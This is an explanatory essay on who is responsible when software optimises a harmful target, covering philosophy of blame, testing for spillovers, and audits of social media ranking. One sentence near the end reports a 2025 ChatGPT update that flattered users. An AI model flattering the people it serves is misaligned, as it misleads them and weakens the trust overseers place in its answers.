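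Nobody can tell these cases apart by studying the software, because careless and reckless companies may solve the same equations. Laufer and colleagues say that telling whether an omission was negligent or deliberate requires evidence from outside the model. In the hospital example, that evidence is the memo. If the company had kept no record of its discussions, the executive's recklessness would look like the engineer's ignorance, which gives companies a motive to write little down.

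Ignorance is itself a fault when it results from an earlier failure to find out. The philosopher Holly Smith gave the example of a doctor who treats a premature baby with a high concentration of oxygen, not knowing that this can cause blindness. He would have known if he had read a recent medical journal, so any fault lies in his failure to read it. Gideon Rosen objected that this failure might also come from innocent ignorance, since the doctor may not have realised how important the journal was. In Rosen's view, a person deserves blame only if the chain of ignorance leads back to a moment when they knowingly did wrong, and we can rarely be sure that it does.

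Rosen's argument would excuse many people who never think about others. George Sher and other critics reply that failing to notice something important can be a fault even if nobody chose it, and this seems right for professionals, who take on a duty to look. A company's failures to look are also easier to identify than a doctor's, because we can check whether someone sent it a warning and whether a test was cheap. Health systems can now compare the bias of possible targets with fairly little data, so ignorance of this bias is getting harder to excuse.

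What counts as careless changes over time. Cooper and colleagues note that programmers once regarded some software bugs as inevitable, but better tools made the same bugs look like sloppy work. In 2010, an engineer who used spending as a proxy for illness could plausibly say that the problem had not occurred to anyone she worked with. After a famous 2019 study showed that the proxy harmed Black patients, an engineer in the same business should have known about the problem. Laufer and colleagues accept that some consequences are unforeseeable, and suggest that recording them when they appear can help set the standard of care for the next designer.

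People sometimes keep themselves ignorant on purpose. Suppose the executive had told his staff not to compare poor and rich patients, in case the result was embarrassing. He wouldn't know that the software harmed the poor, but he would have suspected it and avoided finding out. Courts in many countries treat this wilful blindness much like knowledge. The software cannot correct it, because a program can process only the kinds of data it is equipped to receive, as the Blog of the APA's *Responsibility and Automated Decision Making* (2023) points out. The man's stay in intensive care will not change how the software chooses patients unless a person checks what happened to those it turned down.

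### Accidents or intended results

AI safety researchers tend to treat harmful targets as accidents of design, while Overdorf and colleagues think some may serve their owners as intended. If the hospital company's target is an accident, the company needs a better measure of illness and will welcome one, but if the target serves the company, someone may have to force the company to change it.

Each side can find real examples. Overdorf and colleagues report that Niantic, the company behind Pokémon Go, tried to correct the game's uneven supply of creatures but found this difficult. The unevenness looks like an accident. They also cite a lawsuit which alleged that Facebook had overstated the time users spent watching videos by as much as 900% in order to sell more advertising. They offer it as a case in which a company may behave dishonestly and then escape blame by calling the result a machine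 learning accident. The lawsuit alone doesn't establish what Facebook intended.

Overdorf and colleagues argue that treating a harmful target as a technical flaw can entrench it. Uber could adjust its matching so that drivers of every race and sex earned similar amounts, and it would pass a fairness test while still holding down everyone's wages. Similarly, a lender could ensure that its sub-prime loans, which are expensive loans to people with poor credit, reached every group equally, even though the borrowers might have been better off without them.

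The dispute over accident and design leaves out selection, which may be more common than either. A company may try several targets, keep those that raise revenue and drop the rest. It will then keep a target that raises revenue partly by moving costs onto bystanders, although nobody planned the harm or made a technical mistake. To tell these cases apart, an outsider can watch what the company does once it learns of the harm. The harm was probably an accident if the company changes its target at some expense, but a company that changes nothing until the repair is free found the harm at least acceptable.

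An accident can be someone's fault. A driver who hits a cyclist while looking at her phone has had an accident, but she is to blame for it. So even if the safety researchers are right about how bad targets arise, the companies may still be at fault.

### Many hands

Even when somebody is at fault, it may be hard to say who, because so many people contributed to the result. In 1980 the political scientist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands, when he was writing about the moral responsibility of government officials.

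At least as many people are involved in making and using software. Cooper and colleagues describe how different people may frame the problem, choose the data, select a type of model, train it, compare versions and monitor the chosen one. Any of them may contribute to a harm, and several may rely on components that strangers built for other purposes. In the hospital example, someone exported the bills, someone else decided to judge the software by how accurately it predicted them, and each hospital set its own cut-off. Each of them can truthfully say that the man would have been safe if one of the others had acted differently.

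Thompson proposed judging each official on what they contributed and what excuses they had, rather than concluding that nobody or everybody was responsible. He didn't accept that someone else would have done the same thing as an excuse. The executive is no less responsible when the hospital turns out to be careless too, because responsibility isn't a fixed quantity that people divide among themselves. Cooper and colleagues think that tracing harms through a long chain of components is a solvable technical problem, and they suggest auditing each stage separately.

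The choice of target should also be easier to trace than most software faults. A coding error can be anywhere in a million lines, but somebody usually had to decide what the system would predict, and others had to approve it. A company that cannot say who they were has neglected something basic. However, NEBHE's *A Tech Blame Game* warns that looking for a single culprit can hide serious faults in the system and make a scapegoat of one person. Sacking the engineer would not protect the next patient if the executive's successor had the same reasons to launch early.

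### Nissenbaum's other barriers

In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum identified four barriers to accountability: many hands, bugs, the computer as scapegoat, and ownership without liability. She later revisited them with Cooper and colleagues.

People who blame bugs treat errors as a natural hazard of programming. Machine learning has made this excuse more plausible, because a model that learns from statistics will always get some cases wrong. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system that detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy. When it misses a tumour, its developers can say that they expected some misses, and if its accuracy falls, they can blame a bug. But someone decided that 94% was good enough to sell. The excuse is weaker still when the target is bad, because software that accurately predicts spending has no bug and does exactly what the engineer built it to do.

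Blaming the computer treats a machine as if it could deserve blame. Nissenbaum compares this to blaming the bullet in a shooting. The bullet plays a part in the death but intends nothing. People can also use mathematics as a scapegoat. When journalists found racial bias in risk scores that American courts used, Northpointe, which made the scores, replied that different mathematical definitions of fairness are incompatible and pointed to one that its product satisfied. The definitions do conflict, but Northpointe still had to choose between them and could have given its reasons.

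Ownership without liability means that companies claim strong rights over software while disclaiming responsibility for what it does. They refuse inspection by claiming trade secrecy, and their terms of service exclude claims for damage. Cooper and colleagues recommend strict liability for some of these harms, which would make companies pay without proof of fault. A bystander may not know that the software exists, though he might otherwise be better off than a customer because he never accepted any terms of service.

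These barriers are not permanent. Cooper and colleagues point out that many computer scientists came to expect developers to reduce algorithmic discrimination, and built methods for doing so, though they could have dismissed it as an unavoidable property of biased data. As a result, the excuse that bias is just in the data has become much less convincing.

### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher and programmer Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a harder problem, which remains even when everybody has been careful. He started from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. A manual gives a machine's operator control by describing what the machine will do. If the machine works as described, the operator answers for the results, and if it doesn't, the manufacturer does. But a machine that keeps learning after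 it leaves the factory may do things that neither could have predicted. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept harms for which nobody can justly be held responsible.

One of his examples is a lift that learns to minimise the time passengers spend waiting and travelling. It leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer says the lift had changed its own settings to suit the traffic in the building. Its engineers might be able to prove that total waiting time will eventually reach a minimum, but they couldn't use that proof to predict what the lift will do to a particular passenger on a particular day.

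The manufacturer did control the target, though. Suppose that under one policy 99 passengers wait 20 seconds each and one waits half an hour, for an average of 37.8 seconds. Under another policy, all 100 wait 40 seconds. A lift that minimises the average wait will follow the first policy and leave one passenger waiting half an hour. The engineers can't know who it will be or when, but they can see before selling the first lift that their target permits this, and they could add a limit on the longest wait. Matthias allows that the manufacturer may be responsible for selling a lift without advertising its dangers, but he treats this as a separate point, when it is the main point for harms that come from a badly chosen target.

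The same is true of his medical example, a program that looks for lung cancer where no specialist is available. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, and accepted that it would frighten more healthy patients with false alarms. Matthias thinks this was the correct choice and that the programmer isn't responsible for the false alarms if the program's limitations are known. He may be right that she deserves no blame. But she could defend the choice if a frightened patient asked her to, and someone who has to give such a defence is answerable in a sense that Matthias's gap excludes.

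Other philosophers deny that there is a gap. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp, in *The risks of autonomous machines*, argue that harm caused by such a machine may be nobody's fault, as with many other accidents, and that otherwise designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame. They think the real problem is a control gap, in which a machine poses more risk than is morally acceptable. Königs, in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, asks pessimists to explain when gaps occur and why they would matter. AI Futures' *AI and Moral Responsibility* describes how accountability moved when lifts lost their human operators about a century ago, with the manufacturer answering for faulty design, the owner for poor maintenance and the passenger for misuse. Those lifts didn't learn, so the example doesn't fully answer Matthias, but it shows that people can reassign responsibility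 when a machine replaces a worker.

Nobody deserves blame for some unpredictable harms, probably, but there are fewer of these than Matthias suggested, and they don't include harm from a target that a company kept despite knowing it was bad. Matthias has since shifted his emphasis from prediction to power. He told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule".

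### Taking responsibility without fault

Now suppose the engineer was careful. She searched the literature, tested the software for bias and found nothing, because no one had yet thought of comparing illness among patients with the same score. She still shouldn't be indifferent when she hears about the man in intensive care. Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. Other people will try to console him, but they would think less of him if he accepted their consolation too readily. His feeling differs from a bystander's sadness because he was driving. Williams called this feeling agent-regret, and took it as evidence that luck affects how we should judge people.

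David Enoch, in *Being Responsible, Taking Responsibility, and Penumbral Agency* (2011), agrees that the driver should feel this way but draws a different conclusion. He separates being responsible from taking responsibility. A person is responsible for her own actions whether she accepts it or not. She cannot become responsible for Thomas Jefferson's ownership of slaves, whatever she declares, because it is too remote from her. Enoch uses the term penumbral agency for what lies between these two cases, such as the actions of her young children, the actions of her country and the consequences of her own actions that she couldn't control. She isn't already responsible for these, but she can become so by an act of will, and sometimes she has a moral duty to do so. On this view, bad luck gives the lorry driver a duty to take responsibility, much as finding an injured stranger on the road would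 give him a duty to help, but it doesn't make him guilty.

Choosing to take on responsibility is similar to making a promise. Nobody owes a neighbour a lift to the airport until they say they will drive. But it seems strange that a person could make herself *blameworthy* by choice, as if the careful engineer could become careless by announcing it. Maximilian Kiener, who applied the idea to AI in 2022, avoids this problem by saying that people take on answerability, which means they owe the victim an explanation and a response but don't have to pretend that they did something wrong. People who think responsibility consists only of blame will find this too weak. The man in intensive care may still find it more useful than a confession, because he wants to know what happened and what the company will do for him.

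In *Moral Entanglement*, Trystan Goetze, a philosopher of computing, distinguishes three senses of "taking responsibility": accepting fault, assuming obligations and fulfilling them. A parent whose child breaks a window need not accept fault, but should offer to pay and then do so. Goetze explains such duties by moral entanglement, the extent to which a person's identity and agency are connected to an event. In *Mind the Gap*, Goetze (2022) applies this idea to people who design computer systems, and argues that they have a moral duty to take responsibility for their systems even when they are not to blame for the harm.

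Entanglement is a matter of degree, which helps with the problem of many hands. The engineer chose what the software predicts, and so is more closely connected to what happened to the man than the colleague who exported the bills. The company is closer still, since it sold the software under its own name and promised that the software would find the patients who needed care. The company can't feel regret, but it can take responsibility in the two of Goetze's three senses that don't require feelings, by assuming obligations and fulfilling them.

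### Empty words and crumple zones

One objection is that taking responsibility is empty if it doesn't require fault, because it may then require nothing at all. Chief executives often announce that they take full responsibility for something and then keep their jobs, bonuses and methods. Goetze's distinction partly answers this objection, because a company that assumes an obligation and doesn't fulfil it has broken its word.

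Cooper and colleagues also draw on the political scientist Mark Bovens, who defines accountability as a relationship in which one party has an enforceable obligation to explain itself to another, the "forum", and may face sanctions. The forum might be a regulator, a committee or the victims' representatives. A statement of responsibility means something if it gives a forum a claim it did not have before, which "We take this very seriously" does not. For example, the hospital company could promise to publish what happened to patients below the cut-off, and give an outside panel the right to suspend the product if the results were bad.

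Another difficulty is that only conscientious people volunteer to take responsibility. Mason's *Pitfalls of Being in the World* (2023), which compares Wolf, Raz and Enoch on this subject, argues that ideas about gender, race and class distort people's sense of what they should take responsibility for. A junior engineer who feels terrible may apologise for a decision that an untroubled vice-president made. Enoch's duty to take responsibility also applies to the vice-president, but the vice-president may ignore it.

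Organisations can also push responsibility downwards. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, protecting the technology and its makers as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside. After a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was partly to blame, since investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. But federal investigators also criticised Uber's safety culture and its poor supervision of its drivers, which she had no power to change.

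A nurse who enrols patients in the care programme could easily end up in this position. If she follows the ranking, someone may ask why she didn't notice how ill the man was. AIhub says Elish's account misses that people in the crumple zone also correct the system's mistakes all day, while the system gets the credit for being reliable. If the nurse quietly finds places for three patients whom the software ranked too low, the company's figures improve and nobody learns that the target is bad.

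This objection is a good reason to be careful about who takes responsibility, but it doesn't show that nobody should. The nurse can answer for ignoring an obvious emergency, which was within her power, but not for the choice of spending as a target, which she could not have changed. An organisation that wants to take responsibility for the target's effects therefore has to name someone senior enough to change the target.

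### Whether those who gain should pay

Even when nobody is at fault for a harm, someone has to bear the cost. Matthias notes that society usually spreads the cost of faultless accidents through taxes and insurance. This is fair for lightning, but less so when a company has saved money by using a convenient proxy. Cooper and colleagues observe that uncertainty about who is liable leaves the benefits of these systems with their developers and operators. It seems fairer for whoever gains from the convenience to pay for the harm it causes. Feinberg's example of the hiker supports this view. The hiker owes the owner for the furniture because he saved his own life at the owner's expense.

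Taken literally, the principle gives some odd results. Suppose predicting spending saves the company $300,000 a year and does $2 million worth of harm to patients. If the company owes only what it gained, the patients must bear the other $1.7 million. If the company made a loss on the product, it would owe nothing, though the man would be just as ill. The principle also reaches too many people. The patients who would not otherwise have got places are among the biggest winners, and nobody thinks they should pay for the man's treatment. A driver who saves a minute on a back street gains too, and she may not know that the app sent her past someone's home.

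The hiker differs from these people because he chose to break in. The principle works better for those who both gain from a risk and choose to impose it on others. A company that picks a convenient target does both, even when it could not have known exactly what harm would follow. It should then pay for all of the harm, however much it profited, because it is answerable for having taken the risk for its own benefit. Cooper and colleagues reach a similar answer for a different reason. They would place strict liability on whoever is best able to prevent the harm, to give that party a reason to take great care. The two arguments usually hold the same company liable. They can point to different parties, for instance when a hospital could easily check the software's rankings but gains little from using them, and in that case prevention seems the better guide if the aim is to protect the next patient.

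A company that has to pay for the harm can raise its prices, so the hospitals that saved money by using its cheap product would bear part of the cost. This answers the complaint a company may make that it would be paying for a convenience its customers shared. It also leaves the company better placed than the man in intensive care, who cannot pass on any of what he has lost.

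## Finding the harm before and after launch

A company's data come mostly from its users, so it has to look for the costs that its target imposes on other people. It can predict many of these costs before launch. Others appear only when large numbers of people use the system, and the usual way of testing a change is bad at finding them.

### Five steps before a launch

Suppose a navigation company plans an update that will save drivers time by sending more cars through side streets. Before launching it, the company can take five steps:

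1. Write down what the target leaves out.
2. List everyone the system affects, including bystanders.
3. Predict how each of them could lose.
4. Choose a measure for each loss.
5. Decide which results would stop the launch, before anyone has seen any results.

Some laws require a written assessment like this for certain systems, but it is worth doing even when no law requires it, and doing early, while the target is still easy to change.

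Overdorf and colleagues borrow a distinction from the software engineer Michael A. Jackson that helps with the list of omissions. A requirement describes what should be true in the world once the system is running. A specification describes what the machine must do, and typically mentions only things the machine can sense or affect. The navigation company's requirement might be that people get where they are going without making life worse for anyone along the way, while its specification is to minimise travel time as phones record it. Anything the requirement covers but the specification leaves out, such as noise, danger to children or damage to roads, belongs on the list.

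This works only if the requirement covers the right people. A home-rental platform such as Airbnb could meet a requirement to treat all its guests fairly and still, as Overdorf and colleagues point out, disrupt the surrounding neighbourhoods by changing rents. One way to find the missing people is to ask which limited resource the system allocates and who else depends on it. For a navigation app, the resource is road space, and the others who depend on it include residents, schoolchildren and ambulance patients. The company should talk to some of them, because a resident knows things an engineer probably doesn't, such as what time the street fills with children.

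| Who | How they could lose | Measure | Result that stops the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers with the app | Slower trips once everyone has the update | Trip times, compared with those before the trial | Any increase in the average |
| Other drivers | Queues where side streets rejoin main roads | Crossing times on main roads | An increase of more than 2% |
| Residents | Noise, dirty air, danger | Roadside traffic counters and a survey of residents | More than 10% extra traffic on any residential street |
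| Schoolchildren | Collisions, or parents who no longer let them walk | Speeds near schools, and the number of children walking | Any increase in average speed at school times |
| Ambulance patients | Late treatment | The ambulance service's response times | Any delay that the service traces to diverted traffic |

A company would set its own limits, ideally after asking the people listed in the first column. Engineers use the term "guardrail metric" for a measure that can block a change in this way.

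Large omissions deserve most of the effort. Overdorf and colleagues compare the system a company would build if it knew the true benefit to society with the one it builds from a mistaken idea of that benefit. For a class of well-behaved cases, they calculate that when the error is small, the loss to society grows roughly with its square, so doubling the error roughly quadruples the loss.

The company should fix its limits in advance because a team that has worked on an update for six months will be tempted to explain away a bad result. It also has to allow for chance. Suppose the limit is 10% more traffic and a trial finds a rise of 6%, with a margin of error of 7 percentage points either way. The true rise could be as high as 13%, but a careless team would report that the update had no effect on traffic because the measured rise is not statistically significant. The company should instead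 launch only if the whole range lies below the limit. This rule gives it a reason to pay for a trial large enough to show whether the rise is within the limit.

Chance can also produce false alarms. If a company checks twenty unrelated measures and each has a 5% chance of looking bad by accident, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. It is therefore better to choose a few important measures that can stop a launch, and to repeat the trial when one of the others looks bad.

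### What an ordinary A/B test misses

Most software companies test a change with an A/B test, giving it to a random group of users and comparing them with users who still have the old version. This works well if one user's version doesn't affect anyone else. If it does, the effect is called a spillover, and the comparison can be badly wrong.

Suppose 1,000 drivers with the app commute along the same main road, and each trip takes 30 minutes. The update sends a driver down a side street, which saves her 2 minutes. But the diverted cars hold up traffic when they rejoin the main road, which delays everyone, whichever version they have. The delay is 6 minutes if all the drivers have the update, and proportionally smaller if fewer do.

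| Drivers with the update | Trip with the update | Trip with the old version | Apparent saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30 minutes | – |
| 1% | 28.06 minutes | 30.06 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 50% | 31 minutes | 33 minutes | 2 minutes |
| All | 34 minutes | – | – |

An A/B test finds that the update saves 2 minutes. When the company launches it, every trip takes 4 minutes longer than before. Adding drivers to the test doesn't reveal the delay, because it affects both groups equally and cancels out when the company subtracts one group's average from the other's. If *Y*(*z*, *p*) is the trip time of a driver with version *z* (1 for new, 0 for old) when a share *p* of drivers have the update, the test measures *Y*(1, *p*) − *Y*(0, *p*), which is −2. The company needs to know *Y*(1, 1) − *Y*(0, 0), which is +4.

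The people who live on the side street are in neither group. In the 50% test, 500 extra cars pass their houses every morning, and this doesn't appear in the results.

Spillovers can hide benefits too. In Google's ten-city experiment, comparing diverted with undiverted drivers would have shown the short delay to diverted drivers but missed much of the gain on the congested roads.

### Tests that catch more

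Cluster randomisation assigns whole groups of people to one version or the other. The navigation company could choose twenty similar towns and give the update to everyone in ten of them. The harm would be visible because trips would take 34 minutes in the towns with the update and 30 in the others. Bystanders would also belong to a group for the first time, since residents of a town with the update are exposed to it whether or not they own a phone. If the company paid someone to count cars outside schools, it could compare that traffic between the two sets of towns.

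Assigning whole towns instead of individual drivers makes the estimate less precise. Drivers in the same town share its weather and roadworks, so a thousand of them provide much less information than a thousand drivers scattered across the country. The usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of people in each cluster and ρ is the share of the variation that lies between clusters. With 1,000 drivers in each of twenty towns and a ρ of only 0.01, the 20,000 drivers give about as much precision as 1,820 drivers assigned one by one. Groups that don't affect each other are also hard to find. Towns work fairly well for traffic, but friendships on a social network cross every boundary a company could draw.

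In a switchback test, everyone in a town changes versions together, for instance on randomly chosen days. The company compares the town with itself, which avoids having to find similar towns. But effects can carry over from one period to the next. If the company switches every hour, the queue from eight o'clock is still there at nine, so the company has to discard some data after each switch or use longer periods. The test can't detect slow harms, because a family that decides to move away does so on old-version and new-version days alike. Users may also dislike an app that changes its behaviour from day to day.

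A company can detect slow effects on users with a long-term holdout, which keeps a small random group on the old version for months or years after everyone else has changed. Twitter did this with its feed. According to *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), about two million users saw the newest posts first instead of a ranking chosen by an algorithm. The comparison showed that the ranking favoured right-leaning politicians and news sources over left-leaning ones, but found no evidence that it amplified extreme groups.

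Holdouts require engineers to maintain an old product and leave some users without improvements. They also don't correct for spillovers. A 1% holdout of commuters would still make the update look 2 minutes faster, because the held-out drivers sit in the same queue as everyone else.

A company that forgot to create a holdout may not be able to make up for it later by switching the system off for some users. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 4,965 American users of X, formerly Twitter. The researchers paid participants to use a randomly assigned feed, either algorithmic or chronological, for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved users' opinions on policy and current affairs by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. (A standard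 deviation measures how widely answers spread, and by a common rule of thumb 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.) Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect.

Gauthier and colleagues say this is partly because the algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing after they switched to the chronological feed. The two groups had chosen different feeds before the experiment, so some of the difference may come from who was in each group. Still, a company that tested its algorithm only by turning it off would have concluded that the algorithm had no political effect.

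### Quitting alone and quitting together

An A/B test of TikTok would show what a person loses by giving it up while her friends keep it. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2025), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues asked more than 1,000 American college students about this loss and about what would happen if everyone gave up TikTok together.

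They surveyed students about TikTok in July 2023 and about Instagram in August and September. First they asked users how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks while everyone else kept theirs. A computer drew an amount at random, and a student selected for the deactivation received that amount if it was more than she had said she would accept. Naming a higher price couldn't raise her payment, so she had little reason to exaggerate. Next, users named their price assuming that the other participating students at their university had also been asked to deactivate. Finally, students chose between no change and having all participating students deactivate, themselves included. They could demand money for the group deactivation or give up money to bring it about.

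| Average for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Users demand, to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Users demand, if others have also been asked to quit | $39 | $37 |
| Users would pay, for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
| Non-users would pay, for everyone else to quit | $65 | $39 |

By the usual measure, the apps are worth about $50 a month to their users. Yet 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would rather have everyone quit, even at some cost to themselves. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. A student uses TikTok because being the only one without it is worse, although she would prefer that nobody had it. In their model, the amount a user demands to quit alone equals the value she places on the app existing minus the value she places on being left out. For TikTok, the averages in dollars are 55 = −24 − (−79), so a user would pay $79 on average to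 avoid being left out. The average value of Instagram's existence is also negative, but the median user would need $10 to accept everyone quitting, so the negative average comes from a minority with strong feelings.

The amounts that non-users offered for others to stop using a platform are the most direct evidence of an external cost. The TikTok sample is reasonable, with 336 non-users, 83% of whom would pay something. The Instagram sample has only 25 non-users, 14 of whom (56%) would pay.

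It is less clear why non-users would pay. They may feel excluded, or they may simply dislike TikTok or the sight of other people staring at their phones. Bursztyn and colleagues tried to rule out a general dislike of technology by repeating the experiment with navigation apps, which users did value even when everyone would have to quit. But all the attentive students used navigation apps, so the comparison provides no evidence about non-users. The answers about fear of missing out also came from users. Among Instagram users who wished the platform didn't exist, 76% gave that fear as a reason for staying.

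The design has other weaknesses. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to share their account names and take part, and among Instagram users, those who refused were less likely to wish the app didn't exist. No mass deactivation took place, because it depended on recruiting two-thirds of the students at a university, and the researchers never reached that share at any of them. They admit that their wording came close to deception, though students in the Instagram survey put the chance of reaching two-thirds at 45% on average. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) caution in *Product market traps in social media* that the amounts probably differ for older people and children. And since the students put a value on a platform's existence, the study can't show how much of the harm comes from the target its algorithm is built to optimise.

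### What Twitter's ranking showed people

Research on Twitter has examined the target more directly. The company ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as the chance that a user would reply, retweet or linger on a tweet for two minutes. In the company's own A/B tests, this ranking worked as intended, and people spent more time on the platform than they did with a chronological feed.

For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension saved the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all these tweets, shuffled together. Both feeds reflected whom the person followed, so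 that choice alone could not explain the differences between them.

Tweets in the engagement feed expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger than those in the chronological feed, and among political tweets the difference was 0.75. Tweets in the engagement feed were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 in each case, and they left readers with a slightly worse opinion of those opponents (0.17). Milli and colleagues had preregistered five predictions, and one of them failed. They had expected the ranking to make readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because they thought a company would want its users to come back happy. Readers did report feeling happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious.

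Participants also said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one they were shown. They liked the engagement feed very slightly better overall (0.06), but liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed (0.18). To see what a different target might do, Milli and colleagues scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if she was indifferent and −1 if she didn't, then built a feed from the ten highest-scoring tweets. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement feed.

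But the drop in hostility came almost entirely from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before, and fewer tweets came from political opponents. Asking users what they want improves the ranking for them, but it can still leave out the interests of the people a tweet attacks. A variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced hostility without showing readers more of their own side. These results come from about twenty tweets per person, half of which the engagement ranking had already chosen, and a platform could draw on many more.

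The audit may underestimate the effect of the ranking, because people who learn that angry tweets reach more people may write more of them, and those tweets also appear in the chronological feed. On the other hand, the audit measured people's feelings immediately after reading a tweet, and experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no lasting change in how much users disliked their political opponents. The audit's participants were also younger than typical Twitter users and more likely to be Democrats.

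Later audits had similar results. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) cites audits from 2024 onwards that found amplification of political content and of content from unreliable sources. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), Morosini, Cen and colleagues ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days after the American election of November 2024. A language model controlled each account, following a description of a fictional person, and read both feeds. Polarising posts were 32% more common in the algorithmic feed. Toxic posts were 39% more common, though this was a rise of only about 3.9 to 5.4 in every hundred posts. The increase was 80% for left-leaning accounts, and there was no significant change for right-leaning accounts.

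Morosini and colleagues can't separate the effect of ranking posts from the effect of choosing which posts to rank, because the algorithmic feed also includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. Their simulated users may not behave like people, and the study covers the weeks after an election, which are unusual. But simulated users let them set each account's politics before it saw any posts, which nobody can do with real users.

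### Borrowing measures of well-being

A company that chooses its own measure of harm may pick one that makes it look good. *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being* (Stray, 2020) suggests using existing measures. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, publishes a Better Life Index that covers air pollution, life expectancy, long working hours, life satisfaction and whether people feel safe walking alone at night. Experts have debated these measures for years, and the measures cover whole populations, including people who have never used the product.

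Stray proposes that a company identify and involve the affected community and choose a useful measure with its help. The company would then judge managers by that measure, add it to the algorithm's target, or both. Afterwards it would check what happened and adapt. Judging managers matters because the best remedy may not be a change to the algorithm. A manager responsible for well-being might go back to a chronological feed.

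His main examples are Facebook and YouTube. In 2018 Facebook told its product teams to aim for "meaningful social interactions", after research suggesting that talking to friends online was better for people than passive scrolling. It surveyed thousands of users about which interactions they found meaningful, and trained a model to predict them. Facebook gave up some usage, as related changes to its videos cut the time people spent there by an estimated 50 million hours a day. But it still couldn't observe well-being itself, because that happens in people's lives outside Facebook, and a survey of users leaves out people affected who don't use Facebook. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal published internal memos in which Facebook researchers warned that the new goal was rewarding outrage.

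The length of a test can change its result. YouTube stopped recommending tabloid-style videos, such as one whose preview image showed a baby in a cooking pot. Three weeks later, watch time had fallen by half a percent, but after three months it was higher than before. This is YouTube's own account, but if it is right, a three-week test would have counted against a change that was good for both viewers and the company.

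General measures can also miss specific effects. Gauthier and colleagues asked about life satisfaction in their experiment on X and found no significant effect, although the algorithm had changed people's political opinions.

### Tracing a change to one system

Suppose life satisfaction in a town falls from 7.2 to 7.0 in the year after the navigation company's update. A factory may have closed in the same year, or rents may have risen. The company can compare the town with similar towns that don't have the update yet. If satisfaction fell by 0.15 there too, the company can attribute only the remaining 0.05 to the update. The comparison is more convincing if the company launches in different towns at different times, in random order. The only drawback is some delay.

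Averages can also hide a serious harm to a small group. If 2% of the townspeople live on the affected streets and each of them loses a full point of life satisfaction, the town's average falls by only 0.02 points. A survey of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 0.12 points, and detecting such a small fall reliably would take well over 100,000 people in each survey. Interviewing 100 residents of the affected streets before and after the update would probably be enough. Predicting who could lose helps the company decide whom to interview.

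Several companies may also contribute to the same harm. If three navigation apps send cars down one street, each can show that removing its own cars would make little difference. None of them can test the combined effect without the others' cooperation. For these reasons, a worsening measure of community well-being should prompt an investigation, but it doesn't establish the cause. A company shouldn't take the lack of proof to mean that it isn't responsible.

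### Harms without a number

Overdorf and colleagues argue that no mathematical function can capture everything people need, and that the people who choose the function have power over those it describes. A count of 300 cars an hour doesn't show that neighbours no longer talk across the street. A facial recognition system might be equally accurate for everyone and still make people feel watched wherever they go. A company could ask people to rate these losses from 0 to 10, but the average rating wouldn't show what they had lost or whether a faster trip for someone else could make up for it.

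Rare disasters are hard to test for, even when they are easy to count. If a trial covers 3,000 ambulance journeys and no patient dies because of diverted traffic, the true rate could still be as high as one death in 1,000 journeys, by the statistical rule of dividing three by the number of journeys. It would be wrong to wait for enough deaths to reach statistical significance, so the company has to act on a near miss, or on a paramedic's account of why a street is dangerous.

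The company needs a way to receive reports like the paramedic's. It can give residents a telephone number that doesn't require an account, read the complaints as well as count them, and send someone to stand on the street at half past eight in the morning. It can also let its testers object when something seems wrong but doesn't show up in the measures, as testers at OpenAI did in 2025 before it released a ChatGPT update that flattered users.

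## Limiting the harm by changing or constraining the target

An organisation that finds its target is hurting people can replace the target with a better one, subtract a penalty for each unit of harm, or set a limit that the system must stay within. It can also keep the target and use a guardrail metric to block harmful releases, run the system on a smaller scale, or withdraw it. Each remedy needs different information and fails in a different way.

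### Four hundred cars on a side street

Suppose a navigation app can divert cars from a main road down a side street each morning. Diverting *q* cars saves drivers 4*q* − 0.005*q*² minutes in total. The first car saves about 4 minutes, and each further car saves slightly less as the side street fills up. The diverted cars also expose residents to noise, dirty air and danger. Surveys and traffic counts suggest this is as bad for residents as losing 2 minutes per car, or 2*q* minutes in total.

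The app's target is drivers' time, so it diverts cars until diverting one more would save no time. With *q* cars diverted, one more saves 4 − 0.01*q* minutes, which reaches zero at *q* = 400. By then drivers have gained 800 minutes and residents have lost the equivalent of 800.

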